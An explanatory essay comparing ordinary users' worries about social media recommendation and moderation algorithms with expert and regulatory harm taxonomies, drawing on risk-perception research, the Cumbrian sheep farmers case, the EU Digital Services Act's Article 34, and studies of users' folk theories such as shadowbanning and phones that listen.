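# How ordinary users' concerns about algorithms compare with expert accounts of risk

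## Background: algorithms, harms, and the study of lay and expert risk judgements

Social networks, video sites and online shops hold far more material than anyone could look through, so they use software to sort it. A recommendation algorithm selects and orders the posts, videos or products that each person sees. A moderation algorithm detects content or accounts that may break a platform's rules and removes, labels or demotes them. Users worry that these algorithms make feeds addictive, hide their posts, treat some groups worse than others and spread falsehoods. Researchers and regulators set out their own concerns in harm taxonomies, which are ordered lists of types of harm that guide research, audits and regulation. The two sets of concerns do not match. Long before social media existed, psychologists and sociologists were debating whether such a mismatch means that one side is mistaken,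 in connection with nuclear power and the radioactive contamination of sheep.

### One post's path through a feed

Suppose a nurse uploads a video on how to check for breast cancer. Before anyone else sees it, moderation software compares the file with a database of known illegal material. The software then runs the file through classifiers, which are programs that have learned from labelled examples to estimate how likely a post is to contain, say, nudity. The software removes a video at once if its nudity score is above 0.95. If the score is between 0.70 and 0.95, the software leaves the video up but shows it to fewer people and queues it for human review. The nurse's video scores 0.72, so it stays up with reduced reach until a reviewer sees it. The numbers in this example are invented, but the process is typical of large platforms.

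One of her followers now opens the app. Scoring every post on the platform would take too long, so a first, crude stage of the recommendation algorithm picks out several hundred candidates: posts from accounts the follower knows, and posts that people with similar habits have watched. A second stage estimates how the follower would react to each candidate and combines the estimates into one number:

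score = w₁ × P(watches to the end) + w₂ × P(shares) + w₃ × P(comments) − w₄ × P(hides)

Each P is an estimated probability for this follower and this post, and the platform's staff choose the weights w. Because of the 0.72, the software halves the nurse's score before it sorts the candidates by score, and her video drops from fourth place to sixtieth. The follower never scrolls that far. Whatever the follower does watch becomes data for the next round of estimates.

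The nurse sees none of this, only that her video got 40 views instead of the usual 900. She can't tell whether the cause was a demotion, a dull video or a holiday weekend. Users come up with their own explanations, which researchers call folk theories. A well-known one is the shadowban, in which a platform makes someone's posts less visible without telling them. The nurse would be right to suspect one here, though she couldn't prove it.

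### Harm, risk, and who counts as an expert

A harm is damage that has occurred, while risk combines how likely a harm is with how severe it would be. If a classifier hides a health advice video and a woman who misses it finds a tumour a year later than she might have, that is a harm. The chance that the same classifier will hide health advice across a whole country next year is a risk. The difference matters when reading surveys, because a person who reports being "very concerned" about an algorithm may be describing something that happened last week or something that might happen to somebody else.

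Lay users are people who use or are affected by an algorithmic system and have no professional role in building, studying or regulating it. Experts are the people whom a given study treats as specialists. This definition is deliberately loose because studies select experts differently. One research team recruits people who have published conference papers, another recruits regulators or people with a certain job title, and a gap between experts and the public can depend on whom the team recruited. Expertise is also limited to particular subjects, so an engineer who builds ranking systems may know no more than a lay user about adolescent depression.

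### Slovic's psychometric method

Most research that compares lay and expert views of algorithms takes its methods from psychologists at Decision Research, an institute in Eugene, Oregon. In the 1970s Paul Slovic, Baruch Fischhoff, Sarah Lichtenstein and their colleagues began asking people to rate risks numerically. They wanted to help policymakers, and Slovic's *Perception of risk* (1987) starts from the premise that well-meant policies may fail if officials do not understand how people think about risk.

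The method has two parts. In the first, participants consider 30 activities and technologies, among them nuclear power, handguns, bicycles, vaccinations and food colouring, and order them by the risk of dying that each poses across American society. They give the least risky item a 10 and rate the others in proportion, so that a 200 means twenty times as risky. In the second, they rate every hazard on nine seven-point scales, each of which describes one quality of the risk. Fox-Glassman and Weber (2016), in *What makes risk acceptable?*, kept closely to the wording that the Oregon group had used in 1978:

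| Quality of the risk | 1 means | 7 means | Factor it reflects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntariness | voluntary | involuntary | unfamiliarity |
| Timing of death or injury | immediate | delayed | unfamiliarity |
| Knowledge among the people exposed | known precisely | not known | unfamiliarity |
| Knowledge in science | known precisely | not known | unfamiliarity |
| Newness | new | old | unfamiliarity |
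| Personal control | uncontrollable | controllable | dread (in later studies) |
| Deaths singly or together | one at a time | large numbers at once | dread |
| Gut reaction | people can think about it calmly | great dread | dread |
| Severity of a mishap | certain not to be fatal | certain to be fatal | dread |

The last column comes from a statistical step. Averaging over participants gives a grid of 30 hazards by nine scales, and many of the scales rise and fall together: people tend to judge that the risks they take voluntarily are also well known and controllable. Factor analysis looks for a few underlying scores that could reproduce the whole grid. Two turned out to be enough. The average rating of hazard h on scale j, measured from that scale's mean, is roughly

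rating(h, j) ≈ a(j) × D(h) + b(j) × U(h)

where D(h) is the hazard's score for dread, U(h) is its score for unfamiliarity (the Oregon group's term was "unknown risk"), and a(j) and b(j) show how strongly the scale reflects each. Every hazard then becomes a point on a plane. Nuclear power sat at or near the bad end of all nine scales. X-rays, which also involve radiation, did not come close.

Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1979), in *Rating the Risks*, asked four groups to rank activities and technologies by risk: members of the League of Women Voters (a civic organisation), university students, members of the Active Club (business and professional people who do community service) and a small group of professional risk experts. The League members and the students ranked nuclear power first. The Active Club ranked it eighth, so a finding about "the public" may not hold for every lay group.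 The experts thought nuclear power, police work and mountain climbing were much less risky than the lay groups did, and thought electric power, surgery, swimming and X-rays were riskier.

The experts' ratings closely followed technical estimates of annual deaths, which the researchers could find for 25 of the hazards. The correlation was 0.92 for the experts and between 0.50 and 0.62 for the lay groups. The nine scales suggest that lay people also considered other qualities of a hazard when they judged its risk. The ratings by League members and students could be predicted almost perfectly from how much dread a hazard inspired, how likely a mishap was to kill, and how many deaths the raters expected in an ordinary year and in a disastrous one. None of the nine qualities had any relation to the experts' ratings, yet all four groups gave similar answers when the researchers asked directly about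 those qualities. The experts agreed that people dread nuclear power and do not choose to be exposed to it, but did not count dread or involuntary exposure as risk.

So a good part of the gap was a disagreement about what the question meant, but some of it was about facts. Almost 40 per cent of respondents expected more than 10,000 deaths from nuclear power if the next year were a disastrous one, and over a quarter expected at least 100,000. The US government's Reactor Safety Study had estimated that the worst credible accident would cause 3,300 "prompt" deaths, which excludes later cancers, and that the odds against such an accident in the following year were about two million to one.

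These patterns held when Fox-Glassman and Weber repeated the study in 2013. They recruited 83 Americans online and dropped eight for not reading the instructions. The rank order of the 30 hazards had barely changed. Handguns had the highest average rating at 77, followed by nuclear power at 64, while motor vehicles, which kill and injure far more people every year, averaged 50. The same two factors appeared, and dread counted for more than it had in the 1970s. The replication included only lay people, so it cannot show whether experts' judgements have changed.

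Algorithms do not fit the scheme well. Rafe, Baitullah and Das (2026), in *Latent Profiles of AI Risk Perception*, describe AI as high in novelty and low in perceived control, which would place it among the hazards that lay people rate as riskier than a death count would suggest. But participants in the original task judged the risk of dying, and most of what users fear from a feed is not death. There is no annual count of harms such as loneliness caused by a recommendation algorithm, so nobody can check lay and expert answers against the same figures the way the Oregon group did for nuclear power.

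### Does a gap mean that lay people are wrong?

The simplest explanation for a gap between lay and expert judgements is that the public does not know enough. Sociologists of science call this view, along with the belief that education is the remedy, the deficit model. Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1980), in *Facts vs. Fears*, quote an example from 1977, in which an opinion analyst blamed opposition to nuclear power on a "basic lack of knowledge and facts".

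Lay people do get frequencies wrong, and in a predictable direction. *Facts vs. Fears* also describes studies in which students and League members judged that accidents kill as many people as diseases, when diseases killed about 15 times as many. They also wrongly thought homicide was more common than death from diabetes. Their errors resembled newspaper coverage. The correlation between the deaths people guessed and the deaths two newspapers reported was about 0.70, though the influence could run either way, since editors also print what readers already care about.

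The deficit model also assumes that experts judge risk better than the public does, and the evidence for this is surprisingly poor. *Differences in Expert and Lay Judgments of Risk* (Rowe and Wright, 2001) reviewed the nine studies that had compared the two groups and found little empirical support for the claim that experts judge risk differently from the public, or that they judge it more accurately. The early studies had weak methods. In the later ones, social and demographic differences between the groups confounded the comparison. If the experts in a sample are mostly older men and the lay people are not, age and sex may explain a gap that the researchers attribute to training.

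The claim about accuracy has very little evidence behind it. Wright, Bolger and Rowe (2009), in *Expert Judgement of Probability and Risk*, trace it to a single source, the Oregon comparison itself, which had 15 experts. Those experts could hardly have known a great deal about mountain climbing, spray cans and nuclear reactors alike. The lay groups were also not clearly told that mortality was the standard for a correct answer. If someone rates nuclear power as high risk because exposure is involuntary and an accident could kill thousands, that rating doesn't show that they misjudged death rates.

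In *An empirical test of the relative validity of expert and lay judgments*, Wright, Bolger and Rowe (2002) asked life-insurance underwriters and university students to estimate how often various conditions kill people, a task close to the underwriters' usual work. The underwriters did slightly better on a number of measures but had the same biases as the students. Both groups ranked the causes of death in roughly the right order, and both overestimated the chance of dying from them.

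Wright and colleagues favour an explanation based on feedback. Weather forecasters learn within a day whether it rained, and their probability estimates are excellent. An underwriter who accepts a bad risk may find out only after 20 years of a 25-year policy. When feedback is slow or missing, experience increases confidence more reliably than skill. The same reasoning applies to platforms. An engineer learns within hours whether a change to the ranking formula raised viewing time, but may never learn whether it made anyone's life worse. The engineer's real expertise in raising viewing time therefore does not carry over to judging harm to users.

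Neither lay people nor experts can be assumed to judge risk accurately. The characteristic failure of experts is overconfidence. *Facts vs. Fears* describes a study in which seven internationally known engineers predicted the height at which an embankment would make its clay foundation fail. Each gave a range meant to have an even chance of containing the answer, but none of the seven ranges contained it. In another experiment, students saw a diagram of the reasons why a car might not start, with several branches missing. To account for the missing causes, they should have raised the share given to "all other problems" from about 8 per cent to about 47, but they only doubled it. Professional mechanics with some 15 years' experience did nearly as badly. This result is relevant to any list of harms, whoever wrote it, because people who work from a list give too little weight to what it leaves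 out.

### The sheep farmers

In *Misunderstood misunderstanding* (1992), the sociologist Brian Wynne argued that lay people often know relevant things that experts do not, and that they have sound reasons for distrust that teaching would not remove. He based his argument on a case from Cumbria, in the north of England, where rain deposited radioactive caesium after the Chernobyl accident of 1986.

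Government scientists first said that there would be no effects. In June the government banned the movement and slaughter of sheep in the affected areas for only three weeks, on the scientists' assurance that contamination would soon fall. It did not fall, because caesium stays mobile in the acid, peaty soil of the Cumbrian hills and kept cycling between the soil, the grass and the lambs. The scientists had based their model on clay soils, which lock caesium up. In July the government made the ban indefinite. Restrictions outlasted most predictions by a quarter of a century. Nisbet (2026), in *The co-expertise experience of upland sheep farmers in the UK*, dates the end of the last ones to 1 June 2012.

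In one famous episode, scientists fenced sheep into plots on the hillside to compare whether spreading a mineral called bentonite on the ground would reduce contamination. The farmers told them that hill sheep are used to roaming and would lose condition behind fences, which would ruin the experiment. The scientists ignored this, and later quietly abandoned the experiment for the reasons the farmers had given.

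Wynne's larger point is that people judge a statement about risk together with the trustworthiness of the institution that makes it. The farmers lived beside the Sellafield nuclear complex, where officials had kept much of the truth about a 1957 reactor fire secret. They had also just watched scientists give unqualified assurances, turn out to be wrong and not admit it. Given that record, it was reasonable for them to doubt the next assurance, and a leaflet on caesium chemistry would not have removed that doubt.

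There is reason for some caution in generalizing from the farmers' case. *Making systematic sense of public discontents with expert knowledge* notes that many case studies have portrayed local knowledge as more sensitive to local conditions than the expert account, and that such cases have become favourite sites for research. A researcher looking for a good story will choose a case in which the locals were right. The farmers were also specialists in sheep, and experts helped to settle the matter. According to Nisbet, the restrictions ended after a new expert assessment, whose findings the agencies discussed with farmers, put the likely dose to people who ate a lot of the lamb well below the usual reference level.

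The case supports the narrower claim that people can be authoritative about the part of a system they live with but badly placed to judge the rest. That is enough to refute the deficit model as a general rule. The nurse with 40 views knows that she has lost her audience, but not why, or how many others have lost theirs.

### What the evidence on algorithms consists of

Most of the numbers come from surveys. Closed questions ask respondents to choose from or rate options supplied by the researcher, while open-ended questions let them answer in their own words. Dreksler, Law and colleagues (2025), in *What Does the Public Think About AI?*, draw on a database of about 1,800 survey questions on AI from 218 studies, and warn that results depend heavily on framing, sampling and timing. In *Facts vs. Fears*, two equivalent questions about the deadliness of influenza produced estimates that differed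 by a factor of more than 60. Averages can also mislead. Rafe and colleagues sorted 5,255 American adults by their answers to nine questions on AI risk and found four distinct groups, one of which, with 29 per cent of the sample, showed extreme alarm. Surveys that put the same questions to the public and to AI experts, as the Pew Research Center has done, face all these problems in both samples.

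Interviews, such as Wynne's, uncover concerns that a questionnaire's designer did not think to ask about, but they cover few people. Public consultations, in which a regulator or company invites comments, attract people with a grievance or a stake. Unprompted posts, in which users complain about an algorithm on the platform that runs it, come closest to what people say when no researcher is involved. However, they leave out worried users who kept quiet and any posts the platform had already removed.

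## How researchers and regulators draw up their lists of harms

Experts compile their taxonomies of harms from scientific papers, news stories, human rights charters and platforms' self-assessments rather than from surveys and users' posts. They have to choose which sources to use, decide when two harms count as the same one, and pick the headings. These decisions help explain why discrimination comes first in one list but is spread over several entries in another, and why addiction is hard to find in most lists.

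### Lists made from earlier research

One way to start is to read what other researchers have written. Shelby, Rismani and colleagues (2023), in *Sociotechnical Harms of Algorithmic Systems*, gathered 172 computing papers, noted the harms they described and grouped them by theme. They arrived at five types:

- Representational harms: a system demeans a social group, stereotypes it or leaves it out.
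- Allocative harms: a system withholds a job, a loan or some other opportunity.
- Quality-of-service harms: a system works worse for some groups than for others.
- Interpersonal harms: the technology damages people's relationships, privacy, well-being or control over their own lives.
- Social system harms: the damage is to politics, culture, the economy, public information or the environment.

The first three types are mostly about unequal treatment. This probably reflects the choice of papers as much as the harms that actually occur. Computer scientists can measure unequal error rates with data they already have, whereas compulsive scrolling is more a subject for psychologists.

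The MIT AI Risk Repository, a public database that Slattery and colleagues launched in 2024, collects risks from published taxonomies rather than from records of actual harm. The first version contained 777 risks from 43 taxonomies, sorted into seven domains, which now have 24 subdomains. If five taxonomies describe the same risk, the database lists it five times. The number of entries for a risk therefore measures how often experts have written about it, which may have little to do with how often it harms people.

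Both methods leave out any harm that no expert has yet written up. They also carry over the purposes of the earlier lists. In *A Collaborative, Human-Centred Taxonomy of AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Harms*, Abercrombie, Benbouzid and colleagues (2024) complain that existing taxonomies mostly serve practitioners and governments. Their overview of 14 taxonomies lists the public as the target audience of only one.

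### Lists made from news stories and incidents

In *Automated Trouble*, Saurwein and Spencer-Smith (2021) started from reported cases of harm. They searched the internet in English and German for "social media algorithms" and related terms, and kept media reports and academic papers from 2018 and 2019 that connected an algorithm on Facebook, YouTube, Instagram or Twitter with a harm. When they found an unfamiliar harm, they looked for more literature on it. They then examined what part the algorithm had played in each case and grouped cases with the same mechanism, adding groups until every case belonged to one.

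Sorting harms by mechanism produced five groups: algorithms make errors, users manipulate algorithms to harass people or disrupt debate, algorithms reinforce existing inequalities, algorithms enable harmful practices such as discriminatory advertising, and algorithms strengthen platforms' power over users and markets. This sorting is useful to anyone who wants to fix the problem, since a platform can correct its errors but is unlikely to reduce its own power. It is hard to compare with users' concerns, because users mostly know what happened to them but not how it happened.

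Saurwein and Spencer-Smith count a decision as an error when it conflicts with the rules or intentions of the algorithm's owner. A filter that deletes a photo of a nude statue has erred if the platform allows nude statues. The nurse whose video on breast cancer fell to sixtieth place in a follower's feed loses 860 viewers whether or not the demotion counts as an error. It does if the platform's rules exempt medical nudity. If the rules call for demoting anything that scores 0.72, the software did what its owner wanted, and her complaint belongs under platform power, if it fits any category.

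Like lay people's guesses about causes of death, a typology that starts from media reports may reflect what newspapers choose to print. Newspapers report dramatic failures but usually not a video that gets only 40 views.

Abercrombie and colleagues based their list of harms on more than 1,500 incidents and issues in the AIAAIC Repository, a public database that draws on an estimated 10,000 or more media, research and legal reports. More than 25 volunteers, who had answered an open call in 2023, sorted the cases and made decisions by rough consensus. They asked roughly 50 users of the database what they needed, read earlier taxonomies, and consulted human rights charters for their first definitions. Outside experts commented on the draft.

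The volunteers then tested the draft on real cases. Between February and April 2024 they made over 1,000 annotations of 39 incidents, each person marking which harms an incident involved. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

A score of 1 means the annotators agree perfectly, and 0 means they agree no more than they would by chance. Where they disagreed, the group reworded the definitions and tried again. The resulting list has nine types of harm, such as physical, psychological and financial harm, divided into 69 specific harms.

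Addiction, for example, is hard to separate from other entries. The group defined it as emotional or material dependence on a technology and placed it under psychological harm. But their definitions also mention addiction as a possible result of manipulation or over-reliance, and as a cause of anxiety and depression. An annotator who reads about a teenager unable to put down a video app could reasonably tick all four entries, and the group's tool allows this, so any count of "addiction incidents" will depend partly on the annotators' habits.

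An incident also needs a public record. Annotators may mark a harm as "actual" only if published sources explicitly state that it occurred, and as "potential" if the sources suggest that it is reasonably likely. This rule is sensible for a database, but it makes harms that victims struggle to prove less likely to be recorded. Although the group wanted a taxonomy that the general public could use, nobody outside the working group had tested it when it was published. Other researchers have built a taxonomy from users' own words in Reddit posts.

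### Article 34 of the Digital Services Act

The list with the most force behind it is a legal one. The Digital Services Act is a 2022 EU law on online platforms, which the European Commission proposed after a public consultation. Article 34 obliges platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess "systemic risks" every year. It divides them into four groups:

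- the spread of illegal content;
- negative effects on fundamental rights, including freedom of expression, non-discrimination, privacy and the rights of the child;
- negative effects on civic discourse, elections and public security;
- negative effects relating to gender-based violence, public health and minors, and serious consequences for people's physical and mental well-being.

No single principle divides these groups. Illegal content is a legal category, public health is a field of policy, and mental well-being is a condition of a person. A campaign of threats against a female candidate would fit all four groups.

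To apply this wording, a company's staff typically rate how likely and how severe a risk would be without safeguards (the inherent risk), then rate it again with safeguards in place (the residual risk). Watolla (2026), in *Identifying and assessing systemic risks and mitigation measures*, compared how social media companies did this in their 2024 reports. Before safeguards, Facebook put child sexual abuse material at tier 5, hate speech at tier 4 and intellectual property infringement at tier 2. After safeguards, it put all three at tier 2, based on its own estimate of how well those safeguards work.

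Companies also rate severity on different scales, so a "medium" risk on one platform cannot be compared with a "medium" risk on another. Snapchat used three levels, Pinterest four and TikTok five, while Google used no scale. The Knight-Georgetown Institute, a research centre on technology policy, found that the first assessments largely neglected platform design and were vague about data, metrics and methods. Liberties and EPD's *From First to Second Iteration* found no substantive progress on civic discourse and elections in the next round.

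These documents are a main source for the annual report on the "most prominent and recurrent" risks by the Commission and the European Board for Digital Services, which is made up of national regulators. They published their first report in November 2025. According to a summary by the Polish regulator UKE, *First report of the Digital Services Council on systemic risks* (2025), the main risks included illegal content, dangerous or counterfeit products, dangers to minors and threats to mental well-being, among them the addictive nature of social media. Creatives Unite's *First DSA Report Points to Key Systemic Risks on Large Online Platforms* (2025) also mentions election disinformation, the over-moderation of lawful posts, and advertising systems that let employers target job vacancies by gender.

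Watolla argues that the regulators summarised material they should have examined. The report's chapter on risks follows the four groups of Article 34 in order. It contains no assessment of which risks occur most often or how they vary between countries, and readers cannot trace most claims to their sources. These are serious faults in a report whose legal purpose is to identify the most prominent risks.

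One of Watolla's objections fails, however. She argues that the regulators covered only risks that had already materialised, and quotes their statement that the report "does not present an overview of risks that would have materialised". That statement means the opposite, since the regulators were describing what might happen rather than what already had.

The 2026 report is somewhat better on sources. It draws on the risk assessments of 23 platforms and two search engines, and often separates what companies reported from what civil society organisations observed (European Board for Digital Services, 2026). The regulators still decline to rank the risks. They also explain that they include a risk no company has reported only if several independent experts from research institutions and civil society organisations corroborate it.

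Ordinary users have no direct way to add harms to this list. The Act's preamble says platforms should involve representatives of their users "where appropriate", and suggests surveys and focus groups. The Board cites one survey, in which 93 per cent of Europeans favoured action to protect minors from social media's effects on their mental health. But it uses the figure to support a priority it had already adopted, and the answer reveals little about what respondents would have named unprompted.

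### Who decides what counts as a systemic risk

Critics of risk regulation have a more basic objection than Watolla's. They argue that calling something a "systemic risk" is a political choice about whose problems count and who gets to deal with them.

Much of what falls under Article 34 is already happening. A feed that keeps people watching longer than they would like is working as its designers intended. If the law calls this a risk, a dispute about how platforms make money becomes a task for their compliance departments. The company first describes the problem, estimates its size and proposes a remedy, and everyone else responds to its document. The approach also leaves the underlying business unquestioned, since a company that has reduced the listed side effects may otherwise carry on as before. Terms like "civic discourse" have no settled meaning, so the parties with the most lawyers,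 data and staff have the most influence over their interpretation.

Governments' interests can also shape these lists. Tech Policy Press' *The European Commission's Approach to DSA Systemic Risk Is Concerning* points out that the Commission, which supervises the largest platforms, is not an independent regulator, so political considerations may affect its judgements about speech. Scott (2025), in *Assessing What an EU Report Says About Systemic Risks*, interprets the 2025 report partly as a response to the US government's attacks on the Act as censorship. In the report, the regulators repeatedly stress that the Act protects free speech and that over-moderation by companies endangers it. If Scott is right, transatlantic politics influenced how prominent censorship is in the report and whose censorship it discusses.

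There is still a good case for broad wording, because a closed list made in 2022 would have covered only the harms that legislators knew about then. The Board argues that the framework lets regulators identify harmful features flexibly and keep up with new technology. The best example is addiction, which Article 34 does not mention. The European Commission has nevertheless preliminarily found Meta in breach of the Act over the addictive design of Instagram and Facebook.

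Interpretation can also narrow broad wording. In 2026 the Board wrote that "civic discourse" is not a catch-all for speech that makes debate unpleasant or adversarial. That partly answers the worry about state power, but it does little about the advantage companies have from writing the first draft of every assessment. On balance, the critics are more convincing about who controls the process than about the wording, because a narrower Article 34 would have left the companies just as much in charge of the remaining risks.

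### Where addiction, censorship and discrimination appear

The three concerns have no fixed place in these lists, and often not even a fixed name.

| List | Addiction | Censorship | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shelby and colleagues | No main entry; closest is diminished health and well-being, a sub-entry of interpersonal harms | No main entry; closest is political and civic harms, a sub-entry of social system harms | Spread over three main entries: representational, allocative and quality-of-service harms |
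| MIT AI Risk Repository | No entry of its own; closest is the subdomain on overreliance and unsafe use | Part of the subdomain on disinformation, surveillance and influence at scale | Main entry: discrimination and toxicity |
| Saurwein and Spencer-Smith | No main entry; named among general criticisms of platforms | "Overblocking", an example under errors | Divided between reinforcement of inequalities and enablement of harmful practices |
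| Abercrombie and colleagues | Sub-entry of psychological harm | "Loss of freedom of speech/expression", a sub-entry of human rights and civil liberties | Sub-entry of human rights and civil liberties |
| Article 34 | Not named; fits under minors and well-being | Not named; covered by freedom of expression, within fundamental rights | "Non-discrimination", within fundamental rights |
| Board, 2026 report | "Compulsive or addiction-like behaviour", within the section on minors | "Over-moderation", a risk factor for freedom of expression | Section of its own, within fundamental rights |

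The levels in the taxonomy by Abercrombie and colleagues show how general each category is, not how important experts think the harm is. Loss of life, for example, is a sub-entry under physical harm.

The category names cause more trouble. The MIT repository treats censorship as something a malicious actor does with AI, so a platform's mistaken removal of a lawful post does not clearly fit there. Reduced visibility is even harder to place. In the 2026 report, the Board records the view of some civil society organisations that freedom of expression includes the ability to be seen, but it does so in the section on elections, in connection with political content. Fear of losing reach comes up again where the Board discusses how creators earn money. A shadowbanned user who doesn't post about politics or for a living would have difficulty finding her complaint.

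Users and experts can use the same word for different harms. The Board's section on non-discrimination deals largely with hateful or demeaning content that other users post, and with barriers for people with disabilities or limited digital skills. It includes the possibility that a recommendation algorithm itself puts some groups at a disadvantage only as a contributing factor. If a survey respondent ticks "discrimination" because the algorithm shows her posts to fewer people, a researcher who matches her answer to this section will pair it with different harms.

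## How users notice an algorithm and explain what it does to them

Users usually start with something odd on a screen, such as a friend who seems to have stopped posting or an advertisement that is too well timed, and seldom with a category like "discrimination". They guess at the cause, then test the guess or hear that the same thing has happened to someone else. If the guess holds up, it becomes a folk theory and affects how they interpret the next oddity. They can go wrong at any of these steps, and an algorithm can also harm people who never notice anything odd.

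### When users did not know about the filter

In the mid-2010s many people had no theory about Facebook's algorithm because they did not know it existed. Eslami, Rickman and colleagues (2015), in *I always assumed that I wasn’t really that close to [her]*, interviewed 40 Facebook users in and around Champaign, Illinois. They asked each of them to imagine that a friend had posted something for all her friends to see, and whether it would appear in their feed. Twenty-five of the 40 (62.5 per cent) did not know that Facebook left anything out. They thought they missed posts because they scrolled too fast or visited too rarely.

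The researchers then showed participants two columns, one with everything their friends had posted and one with what Facebook had shown them. Some participants had already attributed the gaps to their friends. Seven had assumed that certain friends didn't post. One thought a friend with family troubles had closed her account, and another had taken a friend's silence as a sign that they weren't close. The filter had affected how these users saw their friendships, but none could have complained about it in a survey because they blamed their friends or themselves.

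The 15 who did know about the filter had mostly worked it out themselves. Twelve had noticed that they saw far more of some friends than of others, and seven reasoned that there was too much material for Facebook to show it all. Only three had heard about it from other people or the news. All seven participants who managed a Facebook page or group knew, probably because Facebook told them how many people each of their posts had reached. None of the six who had never adjusted their feed's settings knew. The number of years someone had spent on Facebook made no noticeable difference to whether they knew.

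Many participants were angry at first, but more than half came to appreciate the filter during the session. When they could rearrange a sample of posts, they moved only 17 per cent between "shown" and "hidden". Of the 30 who replied to a follow-up two to six months later, 24 were at least as satisfied with their feed as before, 21 had started trying to influence what it showed them, and one had left Facebook because she felt lied to.

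The often-quoted figure of 62.5 per cent is not very reliable. Even a random sample of 40 would have a margin of error of about 15 percentage points, and these participants were volunteers from one area. A survey of 464 Facebook users by Rader and Gray, also from 2015, found that 75 per cent did not think they saw everything their friends posted, and only 8 per cent thought they did. It is unclear which figure was closer to the truth at the time, and neither describes users now.

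### From a surprise to a theory

Bucher (2016), in *The algorithmic imaginary*, studied when people become aware of an algorithm. For nine months she searched Twitter for phrases such as "Facebook algorithm" and for "algorithm" together with "creepy", then interviewed 25 of the posters by email. She uses the term "algorithmic imaginary" for how people imagine and experience algorithms and what those ideas lead them to do. Her interviewees generally noticed the algorithm when it seemed to break down. Kayla, a 23-year-old student, had posted about being short of money, used dating apps and looked at nursery decorations for a baby shower. Facebook then suggested dating sites and pregnancy apps side by side. She tweeted that it seemed to think she was "pregnant, single, broke and should lose weight".

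Kayla understood roughly how this had happened, but the resulting picture of herself bothered her. Her complaint doesn't quite fit any of the categories an expert might use, whether privacy harm, stereotype or inaccurate prediction. Bucher's method can't show how common such feelings are, because she looked for people who already used the word "algorithm" and had felt strongly enough to tweet.

Once people know about an algorithm, they speculate freely about how it works. Eslami, Karahalios and colleagues (2016), in *First I "like" it, then I hide it*, found ten folk theories among 40 Facebook users. To learn where these theories come from, DeVito, Birnholtz and colleagues (2018), in *How People Form Folk Theories of Social Media Feeds*, interviewed 28 people aged 19 to 25 about who saw their posts and why. The interviewers wrote each factor a participant mentioned on a card, and the participant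 arranged the cards to show how they thought the platform chose an audience. Most theories combined several pieces of information, from both using the platform and other sources. Participants differed in how readily they changed their minds. A folk theory needs to be useful more than true. Someone who gets more likes after posting in the evening has little reason to find out why. Even a useful theory may not last because platforms keep changing, as DeVito (2021) points out in *Adaptive Folk Theorization as a Path to Algorithmic Literacy on Changing Platforms*. Users form theories about shadowbans in much the same way.

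People can also form a theory about an algorithm they have never used. In February 2016 BuzzFeed News reported that Twitter would rank tweets by relevance instead of showing them in order of time. Users protested under the hashtag #RIPTwitter. *Algorithms ruin everything* (DeVito, Gergle and Birnholtz, 2017) describes the report as false and analyses 102,827 of the protest tweets, about a tenth of them by hand and the rest with software trained on that tenth. Most users who gave a reason objected that the change would violate their expectations of Twitter. Most of their theories were vague, describing the algorithm as an outside force that would change the platform. Users with more specific theories tended to make more specific complaints.

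Researchers disagree about whether a vague dislike counts as a folk theory. *The Algorithm and the User* (DeVito, Hancock and colleagues, 2018) lists four definitions in use. One requires a causal explanation. The definition from the #RIPTwitter study also includes opinions about an algorithm's consequences, such as "this will ruin Twitter". Studies that report how many folk theories users hold may therefore be counting different things.

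### Does the phone listen?

Many people believe their phones listen to their conversations so that companies can target ads. They usually cite an ad for something they had talked about but never searched for.

Jessa, a journalist in her mid-20s whom Bucher interviewed, had such an experience. She and her boyfriend were sleeping on an air mattress that kept deflating, and they often talked about wanting a real mattress. One morning Facebook showed her an ad for air mattresses, and she tweeted to ask how on earth the algorithm had known. Another time, two Nespresso ads appeared while she was drinking Nespresso.

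Bucher doesn't say whether Jessa suspected the microphone, but someone in her position understandably might. She knew what she had said aloud and could see the ad, but not how it had been chosen. The ad may instead have come from her boyfriend's browsing, since he had been looking at mattresses on Amazon and advertisers can link devices that share a home internet connection. Bucher suggests that the coffee ads probably had to do with the time of day.

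Chance also produces more of these moments than people expect. Suppose someone sees 100 ads a day, and each has a 1 in 2,000 chance of matching something she has talked about that day but never looked up. She should expect

100 × 365 ÷ 2,000 ≈ 18

uncanny ads a year. The numbers are invented, but she would probably remember the 18 and forget the other 36,000 or so. Sometimes the order of events is the reverse of what it seems, because an ad that she barely noticed on Monday prompted the conversation on Tuesday.

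Stories from others then reinforce the belief, and some are hard to dismiss. Voice assistants do keep the microphone on to detect phrases such as "Hey Siri". In 2023 the news site 404 Media reported that Cox Media Group, an American media company, was marketing a service called "Active Listening", which would supposedly target ads using conversations near people's devices. The company later said it did not listen to conversations.

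Technical tests have not found the secret recording that users suspect. In the largest, *Panoptispy* (2018), Elleen Pan and colleagues at Northeastern University studied more than 17,000 Android apps. They checked which ones could access the microphone or camera, used software to operate thousands of them on phones, and inspected the data the phones sent out. They found no app that secretly recorded and sent out sound, but one delivery app sent video of its users' screens to an analytics company. In 2019 the mobile security firm Wandera played pet food commercials to two phones for half an hour a day over three days and kept two identical phones in a silent room. No pet food ads appeared on the phones exposed to the commercials, and those phones used no more data or battery than usual.

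Data use is a good clue to whether phones are eavesdropping. Compressed speech takes roughly 24 kilobits per second, so sending 12 hours of it would use about 130 megabytes a day, which people would notice on their phone bills. But an app could convert speech to text on the phone and send less than one megabyte. A search for audio files would miss that, and a check on data use might too. Wandera's test could have detected it through the ads, but only if advertisers had reacted within three days. Phones have also become much better at transcribing speech since 2019. The tests therefore make routine eavesdropping unlikely but don't rule it out, and ordinary tracking explains most of the uncanny ads just as well.

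If so, people who hold this belief are wrong about the microphone but right that companies know things about them that they never chose to disclose. A researcher who asked them whether phones record conversations would count them as misinformed, but one who asked whether they worry about how much advertisers know would count them as sharing most experts' concern about privacy.

### What changes when users know more

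Awareness is now much more widespread. *What is an algorithm?* reports a survey of 2,117 social media users in Germany and the United States, who described in their own words what they associated with the term. In both countries, users generally understood that algorithms work automatically but did not see themselves as taking an active part. The Americans used even more passive language than the Germans. Users do take part, because their behaviour feeds the algorithm's estimates, and those who don't realise this are unlikely to try to change their feeds.

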